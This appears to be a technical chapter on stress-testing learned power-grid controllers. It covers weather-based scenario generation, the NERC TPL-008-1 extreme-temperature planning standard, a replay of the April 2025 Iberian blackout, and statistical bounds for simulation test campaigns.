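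One study modeled three years of hourly wind speeds at ten stations in the American Northwest and examined every group of five. At 6 p.m. in January, the chance that none of the five sites had usable wind was 3.0% for the best group and 27% for the worst. The highest estimated chance that all five reached full output was 0.018%, with a 95% interval from 0.005% to 0.037%. The record has only 93 January evenings, so that estimate depends on the model's extrapolation and on information from other hours and months.

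### Checking a generator before using it

Plots of generated and real days can look alike even when the tail of the generated distribution is badly wrong. The average error can also be small. A generator that is wrong by 30% in one week out of 1,040 and exactly right in the rest has an average error of 0.03%.

Return levels are a better check. The tester can generate 1,000 series of 20 years each and note the worst week in each. If the worst week in the real record is more severe than 990 of these, the generator's tail is probably too thin. If it is milder than 990, the tail is probably too heavy. The check is more demanding if the tester withholds whole years from training, including at least one severe winter.

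The duration of lulls needs a separate check. Suppose wind output is below 10% of capacity for 438 hours a year. That could mean 219 lulls of two hours or three lulls of about six days, with the same distribution of hourly output. A four-hour battery could cover every lull in the first case but only a small part of each lull in the second. An autocorrelation plot would show this difference only if it extended over several days. Counting spells below a threshold, as Strnad and colleagues do, shows it directly.

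To check correlation between sites, the tester should compare how often most of the wind farms are calm together in the real and generated series. The correlation coefficient isn't enough, because it can't distinguish the Gaussian and t copulas in the table, which have the same correlation setting. Combining each site's extremes doesn't work either. Schomer warns in *Weather correlated datasets for power system planning* that a 90th-percentile case at one location may not be one elsewhere, so adding up every site's worst tenth can create a regional shortage far rarer than one in ten.

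The tester should make the same counts for demand and wind together, then run the controller on the withheld severe weeks and on generated weeks of similar severity. If the controller fails much more often on the withheld weeks, the generator is probably missing something that affects the controller's performance, even if all the statistics match.

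## Weather years for planning under the North American extreme-temperature standard

Planners can take severe weather from the historical record instead of generating it. A weather year is a set of temperature, wind and sunshine data from the same year, which planners use to estimate how the same weather would affect a future grid. A new reliability standard, TPL-008-1, will require North American planners to do this for spells of extreme heat and cold. The standard responds to FERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Weather* (2023), which ordered NERC to write such rules.

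### How planners choose the events

The standard, NERC's *Transmission System Planning Performance Requirements for Extreme Temperature Events*, sets out 20 zones. At least every five years, the planners in each zone must agree on one heat event and one cold event. They need at least 40 years of temperature data, ending no more than five years before they choose. Each event must be among the 20 most extreme, ranked by the three-day average of daily highs for heat or daily lows for cold.

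Averaging lows over three days can rank a short, sharp freeze below a longer cold spell. Lows of −15, −20 and −10 °C average −15 °C, while one night at −25 °C between two at −8 °C averages −13.7 °C. NERC reasons that long spells are harder on the grid because demand and generator outages build up. But winter storm Elliott disabled many plants during a very fast fall in temperature, which a three-day average smooths out.

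NERC's *Technical Rationale and Justification for TPL-008-1* (2024) explains why the record must be so long. PJM's five worst cold events in 43 years all came between 1983 and 1994, so a 25-year record would have missed them. The ranking rule is much less strict. If the 20 most extreme conditions in 40 years came from 20 separate spells, the zone would get weather at least as extreme as the mildest of them every two years on average. One long spell can account for several of the 20, so the mildest is probably rarer than that, but planners can still choose an event far milder than a one-in-50-year week.

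NERC also provides a library of events, described in its *ERO Enterprise Process for TPL-008-1 Benchmark Weather Event Development and Maintenance* (2024). For the United States, it uses a PNNL dataset that covers 1980 to 2022 in 12-kilometre cells. The dataset is based on ERA5, a reanalysis, which reconstructs past weather by combining a weather model with observations. NERC recommends cold spells from 1989, 1990 and 1994 and heatwaves from 2006, 2012 and 2021, each for a different part of the continent. It leaves out December 1983, which it identifies as the most extreme cold event, although planners can choose other events that meet the criteria. NERC ranked the events by temperature alone and did not assess wind droughts, so a slightly milder but windless week could be worse for the grid than the highest-ranked events.

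### Which contingencies count, and what counts as failure

Planners build one benchmark case for heat and one for cold, plus a sensitivity version of each that changes generation, demand or transfers between regions. On all four cases, they run steady-state and dynamic simulations of the contingencies from three categories that they expect to be most severe. These contingencies involve outages of equipment at 200 kilovolts or above.

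| Category | Contingency | If a benchmark case fails |
|---|---|---|
| P0 | None | Planners must write a corrective plan, with load shedding allowed only as an interim measure |
| P1 | Loss of one generator, line, transformer, voltage-support device or pole of a DC line | Planners must write a corrective plan, which may include load shedding |
| P7 | Loss of two adjacent circuits that share towers for more than a mile, or of both poles of a DC line | Planners must evaluate possible remedies if the grid could cascade, break apart or become unstable |

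For the sensitivity cases, planners only have to evaluate remedies for the most serious failures, whatever the category. A case fails if equipment exceeds its rating, if voltages leave the allowed range, if outages cascade, or if the grid breaks apart or becomes unstable. Each planner sets its own voltage limits and method for identifying a cascade, so two planners could judge the same result differently.

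The standard leaves out stuck circuit breakers, faults inside substations, failed protection and separate outages that follow one another. NERC argues that most of these are less likely, that protection failures take a lot of work to analyse, and that the benchmark cases already include outages caused by the weather. The Bonneville records weaken the first argument, because most double outages in them involved lines that meet at a substation, and stuck breakers and substation faults are two of the causes of such outages.

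The treatment of power shortages is a larger gap. FERC's order left the adequacy of supply out of scope, so NERC says that if a case has too little generation, it may be acceptable to reduce the forecast demand or add forecast generation until the model solves. A planner who did this for a storm like Uri would remove the shortage that forced Texas to cut customers off.

The North American standard takes effect in stages, according to *Reliability Standard TPL-008-1* (Kang, 2025). Planners have had to divide up responsibilities since 1 April 2026. The rules on events, cases and failure criteria take effect on 1 April 2028, and those on contingency studies and corrective plans on 1 April 2030. ERCOT plans to finish its first assessment by December 2029.

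### From a weather record to a grid case

NERC supplies only weather data and notes that building planning cases from them takes additional work. Planners have to model how the future grid would respond to past weather. Recorded demand from December 1989 would be of little help, because homes and industry have changed since then and most of today's wind farms did not exist.

Suppose a region uses 45 GW on a mild winter evening and another 1 GW for every degree below 15 °C:

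$$D(T) = 45 + \max(0,\; 15 - T)$$

At −5 °C, demand is 65 GW. If the benchmark event brings −17 °C, demand rises to 77 GW, an increase of 18%.

A straight line like this can become inaccurate as more homes switch to heat pumps. The heat a house needs is roughly proportional to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature. For a house kept at 20 °C, that difference grows from 25 to 37 degrees when the outdoor temperature falls from −5 °C to −17 °C, so the heat needed rises by 48%. A heat pump also becomes less efficient in the cold. If it delivers 2.5 units of heat per unit of electricity at −5 °C and 1.8 at −17 °C, its electricity use more than doubles. A demand model fitted before many homes had heat pumps would miss this extra increase.

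Wind output needs more care to estimate because it rises with roughly the cube of wind speed until a turbine reaches full power. If half of a region's wind farms have winds of 4 metres per second and half have 8, using the average of 6 underestimates their output by 25%. According to NERC's *TPL-008 Data Library Documentation*, the library gives wind speed at 10 metres, far below the height of a modern turbine. The American values also give more weight to counties with more people, which is suitable for estimating demand but not wind output. A planner should use the county-level data and scale the speeds up to turbine height. Solar output is easier to estimate from the library's sunlight data, though clouds also vary within a zone.

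Heat also lowers line ratings. If wind stays the same and we ignore sunshine, the current a line can carry is proportional to the square root of the difference between its maximum temperature and the air temperature:

$$I_{\max} \propto \sqrt{T_{\text{line}} - T_{\text{air}}}$$

The earlier city has three identical lines, each rated at 120 MW. If that rating assumes an air temperature of 25 °C and a line limit of 75 °C, it falls to 100 MW at 40 °C. The demand the city can safely serve with one line out then falls from 240 to 200 MW, just as air conditioners are pushing demand up. At −15 °C, each line could carry 161 MW, so cold spells threaten supply mainly through their effects on demand and generators, unless ice or wind brings the lines down.

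Gas turbines produce less in hot air because it is thinner, and power stations break down more often in extreme heat and cold. Ekisheva, Claypool and colleagues, in *Power system resilience against extreme temperatures*, studied one Midwestern location from 2015 to 2023 and found that conventional generators failed at a fairly steady rate between about −12 and 18 °C and more often outside that range. Unavailable capacity averaged 3.5% but reached 48.1% in the worst hour, and the day's minimum temperature explained only 7.4% of the variation. A planner who reduces every plant's output by its average loss at a given temperature will therefore miss the worst hours, when many plants fail together.

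### Past weather, detrended weather and climate projections

Reanalysis describes weather that really happened, so its combinations of cold, wind and cloud are physically possible. But it reflects the past climate, and NERC's library gives no extra weight to recent events. The library's cold spells may therefore be colder, and its heatwaves milder, than planners should expect in the 2030s.

Detrending is meant to correct for this by shifting past temperatures to match a later climate. If a region's winters have warmed by 0.4 °C a decade, a planner studying 2029 would add 1.6 °C to a cold spell from 1989. The −17 °C event becomes −15.4 °C, and demand in the example falls by 1.6 GW. This assumes that the coldest days have warmed as much as the average day, which is hard to check because there are so few very cold days.

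Climate projections can contain heatwaves hotter than any on record. Global models use cells too large for a power-grid study, so researchers downscale the results to add local detail. The Pan-European Climate Database from ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission operators, combines reanalysis of past years with projections from climate models. Sup3rCC, from the American laboratory NREL, uses generative adversarial networks to turn global projections into hourly data for the United States at a resolution of about 4 kilometres. The networks can't correct a global model that produces too few long cold spells in the region.

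As a compromise, planners can use the PNNL dataset, whose runs for 2020 to 2099 replay past weather in a warmer atmosphere. Planners can then compare the same event in two climates, but the runs can't produce a new sequence of weather. NERC has not used them in its library so far, but FERC (2025) expects NERC to add future projections.

### How bias correction can damage extremes

Climate models have systematic errors, so users adjust the output to match observations. The simplest correction subtracts the average error. If a model is 2 °C too warm on average but 5 °C too warm on the coldest nights, those nights are still 3 °C too warm after the correction, and the demand estimate in the example is 3 GW too low.

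Quantile mapping corrects each part of the distribution separately:

$$x' = F_{\text{obs}}^{-1}\left(F_{\text{model}}(x)\right)$$

F is the share of values at or below x, so the correction gives the model's coldest 1% of nights the temperatures of the observed coldest 1%. This works well where there are many observations, but 40 winters of 90 nights contain only 3,600 nights. The coldest 0.1% is fewer than four nights, which may all come from one cold spell. That spell would then determine the correction for every extremely cold night in the projection.

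Days hotter than any in the calibration period have no observed equivalent, and software that caps them at the old record erases the unprecedented heat the planner wanted to study. Quantile mapping can also exaggerate a trend. If observed temperatures vary 1.5 times as much as the model's and both are normally distributed, a projected warming of 2 °C becomes 3 °C. Correcting temperature and wind separately also keeps the order of the model's days, so if the model's coldest days are calm too rarely, the corrected series will have the same fault. A tester should compare the worst weeks before and after correction and find the cause of any large change.

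### Stress tests without probabilities

Planners can also study severe events without estimating how likely they are. One example is *Stress Testing the Southwest Power Pool* (2026), a study of a central United States grid operator by the Energy Systems Integration Group (ESIG), an association of grid specialists. It applies weather from four past events to a model of the 2029 grid: the cold of February 2021, the heat of summer 2011, a wind drought later that summer, and a compound event in early 2010.

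In *Stress Testing Methods to Evaluate the Role of Interregional Transmission*, Okullo describes how planners define the events, identify what drives the risk, vary plant outages, renewable output, demand and transmission limits, and then simulate several days. The method uses synchronised weather across neighbouring regions and resamples historical data to generate other plausible plant outages and renewable output for each event. Okullo reports that coordinated imports helped avoid outages even when the neighbours were also under stress. That result depends on how much power the neighbours can spare, which was very little during Winter Storm Elliott, so it helps that the study tried several assumptions about them.

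Planners can't tell from a pass-or-fail result how much is missing. In *Novel method for stress testing energy systems under extreme weather events*, Ho-Tran, Launer and Pfenninger-Lee measure this with a "survival surface", which marks the combinations of external transmission, storage and backup generation that are just enough to get through an event. They demonstrate it on a cold spell with little wind in December 2007, first for Germany and then for central Europe.

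Suppose a cold spell leaves a region 10 GW short for 48 hours. With L gigawatts of imports, B gigawatts of backup generation and S gigawatt-hours of fully charged storage, the surface is

$$L + B + \frac{S}{48} = 10$$

A region with 4 GW of imports, 3 GW of backup and 48 GWh of storage can cover 8 GW, so it falls 2 GW short. It could add 2 GW of backup or 96 GWh of storage, among other options. Ho-Tran and colleagues recommend moving to the nearest point on the surface, but which point is nearest depends on how each axis is scaled, and that point may not be the cheapest to reach.

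Okullo argues for leaving out probabilities because ordinary probabilistic methods often mask outliers, and because doing so avoids having to assign a precise probability to a very rare event. This is reasonable, since a 40-year record can't distinguish a one-in-100-year event from a one-in-500-year event with any confidence. But without probabilities, planners can't rank events by risk. Suppose event A leaves 5,000 MWh of demand unserved once in ten years and event B leaves 50,000 MWh unserved once in 1,000 years. A stress test would put B first, even though A leaves an average of 500 MWh unserved per year and B only 50.

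Planners can often avoid this problem by calculating how frequent B would have to be for its average loss to match A's, which here is once in 100 years. If every plausible estimate for B is rarer than that, A has the higher average loss, and planners don't need an exact figure. If the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, the ranking remains uncertain, and planners may still prefer to prevent B because a single enormous blackout does more harm than its average loss suggests.

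### Using planning cases to test a learned controller

These cases could give testers operating points in which demand, generation and line ratings all match the same regional weather. They also come with contingencies and limits that planners already have to use. The standard allows redispatch and switching only if they can be done within the time the equipment ratings permit, which is a good rule for a controller too.

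Two benchmark events are far too few to train a controller or estimate its failure rate, and developers could easily tune a controller to both. NERC's library lists up to 40 extremely hot days and 40 extremely cold days per zone, so a tester could withhold some from developers. Testers should withhold whole events, because two days from the same cold spell are nearly the same test. They should also restore any demand that planners removed to make a case solve.

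Timing is the main obstacle. A controller that acts every few minutes needs a continuous series, but a benchmark planning case describes one moment, the dynamic simulations cover only the immediate aftermath of a fault, and the weather data are hourly. Suppose wind output falls by 1,200 MW in an hour and other plants can add 150 MW every five minutes. If the tester draws a straight line between the hourly values, wind output falls by 100 MW every five minutes and the other plants can keep up. But if 600 MW of the fall comes in the first ten minutes, they are 300 MW short. Testers therefore have to add realistic variation within each hour, preferably from high-frequency records of similar weather.

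Testers also need the days around the peak. In December 1990, the coldest conditions reached the Pacific Northwest on the 21st and the Southwest on the 23rd, so the power that neighbouring regions could spare changed from day to day. The library's hourly files contain only the ranked days, so a tester who wants the worst day to start with half-empty batteries and some plants already broken has to simulate the days before it from the original data.

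## Replaying the Iberian blackout of 28 April 2025

On 28 April 2025, despite mild, sunny weather, mainland Spain and Portugal lost all power in about 90 seconds as rising voltage disconnected one group of power plants after another. ENTSO-E's *28 April 2025 Blackout* (2026) describes it as the first European blackout of its kind. A panel of 49 experts investigated and published a final report in March 2026. Testers can use such findings to rebuild the event in a simulator and put a controller in charge of the simulated grid.

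### From oscillations to collapse

This sequence comes from *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), the ENTSO-E panel's briefing, and from *Anatomy of a Blackout*, Power Magazine's summary of the full report.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:03–12:08 | The grid oscillates at 0.63 Hz because of unstable converters in southern Spain |
| 12:19–12:22 | Large parts of the European grid swing against one another at 0.2 Hz |
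| From 12:32:00 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW, and smaller wind and solar units by 208 MW; net demand on distribution grids rises by about 317 MW |
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips and disconnects 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW of solar disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17–12:33:18 | Another 928 MW of wind and solar disconnects in several provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
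| 12:33:21 | The AC lines to France disconnect |
| 12:33:24 | The DC link to France disconnects and the grid collapses |

The three groups of disconnections total 2,010 MW, under a tenth of the 25,638 MW of demand that Spain then lost, according to Digital Substation. The last group may have been larger than the table shows, since Modern Power Systems reports that the change in frequency suggested more than 1,100 MW.

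Operators had damped the oscillations by reducing exports and reconnecting lines. Both steps raised the voltage on the 400-kilovolt (kV) grid, but it was still below 420 kV when the final rise began.

### How an overvoltage cascade spreads

High-voltage lines both produce and absorb reactive power. The amount a line produces depends on its voltage, while the amount it absorbs grows with the square of its current. A lightly loaded line therefore absorbs less and leaves a larger surplus, which pushes the voltage up and makes high voltage worse. For example, a line that produces 60 megavolt-amperes reactive (MVAr) and absorbs 40 at its usual current has a surplus of 20. If the current halves, the line absorbs only 10 MVAr and the surplus rises to 50.

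Spain's large renewable plants absorbed reactive power in a fixed ratio to their output, whatever the voltage:

$$Q = P\,\tan(\arccos \text{pf})$$

At a power factor of 0.98, a plant absorbs reactive power equal to about 20% of its active power output. *The Iberian Blackout* (Albustami and Taha, 2025), since updated with the panel's findings, estimates that the 500 MW fall in output removed about 100 MVAr of absorption. The Granada trip removed another 165 MVAr at once.

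Leaving out time delays and the response of voltage controls, plant i disconnects when

$$\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{tripped}} S_{ij}\,Q_j \ge h_i$$

where Q_j is what plant j was absorbing before it tripped, S_ij is the resulting voltage rise at plant i for each MVAr, and h_i is how far plant i is below its disconnection voltage. Suppose every 100 MVAr lost raises the voltage at two nearby plants by 0.6%. Losing 165 MVAr raises it by 1%, which disconnects the plant with a margin of 0.8%. If that plant was absorbing 100 MVAr, the total rise becomes 1.6%. The other plant, with a margin of 1.5%, would have survived the original loss but now disconnects too.

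A protection relay responds to the voltage it measures, often behind the plant's transformer. When the Granada transformer tripped, its 400 kV side was at an acceptable 417.9 kV, but its fixed tap setting made the voltage on the 220 kV side higher relative to normal.

Automatic load shedding worked as designed, but it responds to low frequency and can make an overvoltage worse, because disconnecting customers leaves the lines more lightly loaded. A controller trained to keep line loadings low could also worsen an overvoltage, and its reward might even increase as the blackout approached.

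### The dispute over responsibility

The panel attributed the blackout to a combination of factors and said its report does not assign liability. Several large conventional generators had provided the required reactive power less than 75% of the time. Operators manually switched shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, and only about 58% of the reactor capacity was connected at 12:32. Spain also allowed up to 435 kV on its 400 kV grid, which left little or no margin before plants disconnected.

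Red Eléctrica, the Spanish transmission operator, denies responsibility. In a statement headed "Red Eléctrica did not fail", it said that the report showed no breach or conduct on its part that could have caused the blackout (Red Eléctrica, 2026). It pointed to the oscillations, incorrect plant disconnections and generators whose voltage control did not meet the rules. Red Eléctrica (2025) had already argued that reactors cannot replace the fast voltage control that generators were required to provide.

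The generators' association, Aelec, said that its members had met the rules and that voltage control was Red Eléctrica's job (Spain in English, 2025). *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), by the American research institute EPRI, notes that there were more than 100 manual switching actions that morning and that the number of voltage-controlling units scheduled was the lowest of any day in 2025. Two Aelec members, Iberdrola and Endesa, paid for that review, and Red Eléctrica had a representative on the expert panel. pv magazine interprets the panel's report as spreading responsibility across the operator, the generators and the regulations.

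Red Eléctrica's operations director claimed the blackout would not have happened if generators had met their obligations. A good enough replay could test this claim by setting the generators' reactive power to the required values, but it couldn't settle who was legally responsible for the voltage.

### What a replay needs

| Input | Why it matters | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state, including reactors and transformer taps | Determines each plant's margin | Operators had disconnected some reactors minutes earlier, when oscillations lowered the voltage |
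| Control settings | Determine which equipment responds to voltage | Renewable plants followed a fixed power factor, and the DC link kept sending constant power |
| Actual and required protection settings | Determine when plants disconnect | Some plants had thresholds below the required level or tripped without a delay |
| Small solar units | Their loss raises net demand and changes line flows | Grid operators could not monitor most units below 1 MW |
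| Synchronised measurements | Establish the order of events | Some clocks were not accurate enough to order the fastest trips |

A tester who used the required protection settings would keep some plants connected that tripped in the blackout, and the simulated grid might survive without help from the controller. Using the actual settings reproduces the event more faithfully, but the test becomes less relevant once owners correct those settings, so it is worth running both versions.

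Some of the missing data may never be found. WattClarity's *Final Report released 'Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal'* (2026) quotes the panel as saying that owners had no fault recordings for some generators that tripped, so the panel could not identify why they tripped. The panel also warned that its sequence of events may omit some trips. Albustami and Taha studied the effect of such gaps on four test grids. When they knew the voltage at each plant to within 0.2%, they could rule out further trips for 110 of 185 disturbances. With only transmission-side measurements, they could not reach a conclusion about 98% of the plants.

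### What simulations have reproduced

The voltage at Granada rose by 16–17 kV in about a minute, but the panel's static models reproduced only 3–4 kV of that, according to Albustami and Taha. The panel's simulations indicated that larger reactive-power reserves could have prevented the cascade, but that more inertia, the energy stored in spinning machines, would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronized with the rest of the European grid. The conclusion about reserves is plausible given the mechanism, but models that miss most of the voltage rise are a weak basis for estimating how large the reserves needed to be.

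Albustami and Taha tried to reproduce the blackout's mechanism on a synthetic grid with 2,000 buses, which is not a model of Iberia. In 57 simulations of a milder version, some plants tripped but the grid never collapsed. They then changed ten conditions to make the grid more like Spain's, including by adding renewable plants, removing conventional generators, weakening links to neighbours and creating a surplus of reactive power. When renewable output fell by 708 MW over 48 seconds, 15 plants tripped within two seconds of one another, and the area separated from the rest of the grid about four seconds after the first trip. Load shedding then raised voltages at the remaining plants to as much as 31% above normal.

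The simulated events follow a similar order to the real ones, but at different speeds. The voltage rose more slowly than in the real event, by about 10 kV in 48 seconds when no plants tripped, and the plants then disconnected faster. The study is good evidence that this mechanism can bring down a large grid, but its simulation is not detailed enough to judge what a particular action would have done in Spain.

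### Which simulators could contain the failure

DC models are no use for replaying this blackout, and even AC power flow can be misleading. AC power flow can show high voltages on the transmission grid, but a tester who checked only those voltages would have found an acceptable value at Granada.

A dynamic simulation can represent the voltage rise and separation if it includes the plants' transformers, voltage relays and control settings. The earlier oscillation from unstable converters may need a more detailed model. *Rethinking the green power grid for stability, not just for climate* (2026) distinguishes the voltage problems that started the blackout from the frequency disturbances that ultimately separated Spain from France. A model of voltage alone would miss the frequency disturbances.

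Grid2Op is a poor fit for replaying this blackout because it has built-in voltage control and bases disconnections on overloads. A test that counts only line overloads would not reproduce this failure, however many outages it included.

### When the controller changes what happens next

Replaying any blackout raises a counterfactual problem, because the controller's actions might have changed what happened next. Suppose the controller connects a reactor at 12:32:30 and lowers the voltage at Granada by 3 kV. The transformer that tripped at 12:32:57 might then stay connected. If the simulator disconnects it anyway to match the record, the controller gets no credit for preventing the trip. If the simulator leaves it connected, the tester is relying on a model of what would have happened, which no recording can confirm.

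The tester can reduce the problem by replaying only events that the controller could not have influenced, such as the weather and changes in market schedules. The model should calculate the trips from the voltages and relay settings. Some events are hard to classify. For example, investigators don't know why some of the 208 MW of smaller wind and solar generation was lost. The controller could not have prevented the loss if it followed a schedule, but might have if high voltage disconnected the generation, so the tester should run both cases.

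A replay that starts at 12:32 stays close to the record, but the controller starts with a grid that human operators had already pushed towards high voltage. Starting at noon lets the controller choose a different response to the oscillations, but the model must then simulate another half hour of events, including the oscillations. If it omits them, the operators' decision to reconnect lines looks like a mistake, and a controller that leaves those lines open gets credit for avoiding high voltage without having to damp the oscillations.

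Before handing control to the learned controller, the tester should check that the simulator reproduces the blackout when given the operators' recorded actions. This check is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the simulator will respond correctly to different actions, because several combinations of unknown settings could produce the same recorded voltages.

The replay also needs to give the controller realistic response times. A controller that acts every five minutes would have had about a one-in-five chance of making a decision between 12:32:00 and the Granada trip. The panel concluded that manual voltage control was too slow for the last 38 seconds, so a test that lets the controller switch reactors instantly would give it equipment that Spain did not have.

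### Varying the replay

A single replay can't provide a failure rate, because the tester chose that day for its outcome. A controller may also pass because of behaviour that is dangerous at other times. For example, one that always keeps every reactor connected might pass a replay that starts at 12:32, but it could have caused dangerously low voltage during the oscillations a few minutes earlier. The test should also include days with high voltage and no blackout. 22 and 24 April, which EPRI's review of grid performance covers, would be natural candidates.

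Varying the conditions shows which ones determine the result. Albustami and Taha did this on their 2,000-bus grid, changing one condition at a time:

| Change | First plant trips | Area separates |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.2 s | 19.2 s |
| Renewable output stays constant | Not within 100 s | Not within 100 s |
| Renewable plants control voltage | Not within 100 s | Not within 100 s |
| Tripped plants' reactive absorption continues | 15.2 s | 55.1 s |
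| Plants trip after 0.05 s of high voltage, not 1 s | 14.2 s | 16.5 s |
| Smallest starting margin is 2%, not 1% | 22.7 s | 32.7 s |
| Smallest starting margin is 4% | 79.5 s | 81.7 s |

A controller that needs 20 seconds to act would be too late in the original run, but with a 2% margin it could act before the first trip. The tester should therefore vary the margins, the relay delays and the size of the output reduction, and test the controller in each case.

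In the same study, Albustami and Taha look for other dangerous disturbances with a screening method that estimates the voltage at each relay without simulating every event in full. Of 74 disturbances on the 2,000-bus grid, it flagged all 33 that caused further trips in full simulation, along with 11 that did not. Screening took 220 seconds, compared with about three hours of computing for the full simulations. They checked the method only against simulations of the same models, so it could share those models' errors.

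Replaying other blackouts would test different weaknesses. Before the fast cascade of August 2003 in North America, lines in Ohio sagged into trees over about an hour while still within their ratings. A simulator that trips only overloaded lines would need those outages as inputs, but it could represent some of the overloads that followed. In South Australia in September 2016, storms damaged transmission lines, and wind farms then cut their output because a protection setting limited how many voltage dips they would ride through. The operator's models did not include that setting, so a tester using them beforehand would have missed the failure. In both cases, as in Spain, investigators had to find out how equipment had behaved before they could reconstruct the event.

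There appears to be no published test of a learned controller on a reconstructed blackout, though the search was limited. *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (2024) describes a controller that removes lines and adjusts generators to prevent blackouts, but its tests use Grid2Op. Albustami and Taha have published their code, so a developer could test a learned voltage controller in their 2,000-bus simulation without waiting for a full model of the Iberian grid.

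## How much confidence a finite simulation campaign gives

In the final test of the 2026 AI4RealNet challenge, the Amsterdam controller failed in 19 of 208 simulated weeks, or 9.1%. Another 208 weeks would have given a somewhat different figure. Statistics can bound the controller's underlying failure rate if the simulated weeks are independent and the scenario generator and simulator are accurate.

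### The exact binomial bound

Suppose the controller fails in each of n independent weeks with the same probability p. The chance of k or fewer failures is

$$P(K \le k) = \sum_{j=0}^{k}\binom{n}{j}p^j(1-p)^{n-j}$$

For k observed failures, the lower limit of the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval is the failure probability p at which k or more failures would have a 2.5% chance, and the upper limit is the value of p at which k or fewer would have a 2.5% chance. For 19 failures in 208 weeks, the interval runs from roughly 6% to 14%.

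If the controller never fails, only an upper limit is of interest, and the whole 5% can go on that side:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1-0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation, known as the rule of three, works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Even a perfect result over 208 weeks would show only that the failure rate is below 1.4%. To show that it is below one in 10,000 weeks, a tester needs about 30,000 weeks without a failure, or 577 simulated years. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* reports that the Amsterdam controller took about 84 seconds of computing per week in the challenge. At that speed, its decisions alone would take 29 days on one machine.

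A good controller can easily fail this test. The last column below gives the chance of passing for a controller whose true failure rate is once in 30,000 weeks, a third of the maximum allowed.

| Failures allowed | Weeks needed | Chance that the good controller passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 37% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 53% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 65% |
| 5 | 105,000 | 86% |

The tester has to choose a row before starting. Someone who plans for 30,000 weeks, sees one failure and then extends the campaign to 47,400 weeks has given the controller two chances to pass. A controller that fails on average once in 10,000 weeks would then pass 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

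Chen and Weng (2026), in *Betting for Sim-to-Real Performance Certificates*, describe a method that lets the tester stop at any time. A gambler starts with a wealth of 1 and bets against the claim that the failure rate is μ. After each run, with y = 1 for a failure and y = 0 for a success, the wealth becomes

$$M_t = M_{t-1}\left[1+\lambda_t(y_t-\mu)\right]$$

where λ is the stake, chosen before the run. If the claim is true, the wealth doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The tester can therefore reject the claim as soon as it does. The boldest possible bet on success multiplies the wealth by 1/(1 − μ) after each success and loses everything at the first failure. With μ at one in 10,000, it reaches 20 after about 30,000 successes, the same number as before. A more cautious bet can survive a failure but takes longer.

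The usual normal approximation is simpler but riskier. It gives a confidence interval of zero width when there are no failures, and *Fast Universal Algorithms for Robustness Analysis* (2008) warns that its real coverage can fall well below the stated level for rare events, even with very large samples. The Clopper–Pearson interval is conservative and often wider than necessary. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (2024) tightens it by adding a random number to the count, which helps mainly with small samples.

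### Runs that share weather, load series or seeds

Thirty thousand simulated weeks aren't 30,000 independent weeks if many of them replay the same cold spell. Suppose a campaign uses m runs from each weather year, and any two runs from the same year have a correlation of ρ in whether the controller fails. The effective number of runs is then

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

European adequacy studies, which check whether supply will meet demand, use a typical simulation design. *Incorporating climate change effects into the European power system adequacy assessment* (2024) describes a study that combines 35 climate years with 20 random draws of plant outages, for a total of 700 runs.

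| Correlation within a year | Effective runs, 20 draws per year | Effective runs, unlimited draws |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 700 | Unlimited |
| 0.2 | 146 | 175 |
| 0.5 | 67 | 70 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 |

When outcomes are substantially correlated, extra outage draws add almost no information. The same is true of runs that share a load series or a random seed, if sharing it fixes something that affects the outcome, such as when attacks occur.

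Wilson and Zachary's *Using extreme value theory for the estimation of risk metrics* uses almost 25,000 hourly readings of British demand and wind, but from only seven winters. The expected shortage ranged from 0.15 hours with one winter's weather to 16.77 hours with another's. Because readings within a winter depend on one another, Wilson and Zachary resampled whole winters and got a 95% interval of about 2 to 10 hours a year. They say even this interval is arguably too narrow, because it treats the worst of the seven winters as the worst that can happen.

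Short weather records also tend to make a system look safer than it is. In a British planning model with 36 years of weather, *Importance subsampling* (2019) found that 92% of single-year runs underestimated how much peaking capacity the system needed, typically by about 20%. A tester who uses 40 weather years should therefore report results year by year. If the controller gets through all 40, the exact form of the rule of three gives a 95% upper bound of 7.2% on the share of years with weather that defeats it, however many outage draws each year had.

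### Comparing two controllers on the same scenarios

Testing two controllers on the same scenarios makes it easier to tell which is better. In most weeks both succeed or both fail, so those weeks don't help distinguish them. McNemar's test uses only the weeks in which one controller succeeds and the other fails. If the two are equally good, each is equally likely to be the one that succeeds in any of these weeks.

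The Amsterdam team tested its controller this way over 764 scenarios, removing one component at a time. Removing either the part that prepares for scheduled outages or a pool of extra substation layouts cut the number of completed runs from 706 to 689. In the outage test, the full controller completed 23 of the 29 scenarios that only one version completed, and a fair coin would give a split at least that uneven only 0.2% of the time. In the layout test, it completed 42 of 67 such scenarios, and the corresponding probability is 5%. A comparison of totals that treated the two sets of runs as unrelated would give about 12% for both components, which is inconclusive.

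The team reports that six of the nine components helped, each at the 5% significance level. But if all nine components were useless and the tests were independent, there would still be a 37% chance that at least one would appear to help. A simple correction is to divide the 5% threshold by nine, and only three components meet the stricter threshold. The component that opens lines to avoid attacks narrowly fails, with a p-value of 0.7% against a limit of 0.56%.

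### Tuning on one validation set

Choosing the controller with the highest measured score tends to overstate its true performance. Suppose 14 versions all have a true completion rate of 88%. Over 208 weeks, chance alone gives each measured rate a standard deviation of about 2.3 percentage points. If the sampling errors were independent, the highest of the 14 measured rates would average almost 92%. Testing the versions on the same weeks makes their sampling errors similar, which reduces the bias but doesn't eliminate it.

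The Amsterdam controller completed five more weeks in the final test than in validation, so there is no sign of this bias in its completions, though the difference could easily be due to chance. Its score fell by 8.5 points, and tuning may have contributed to the drop.

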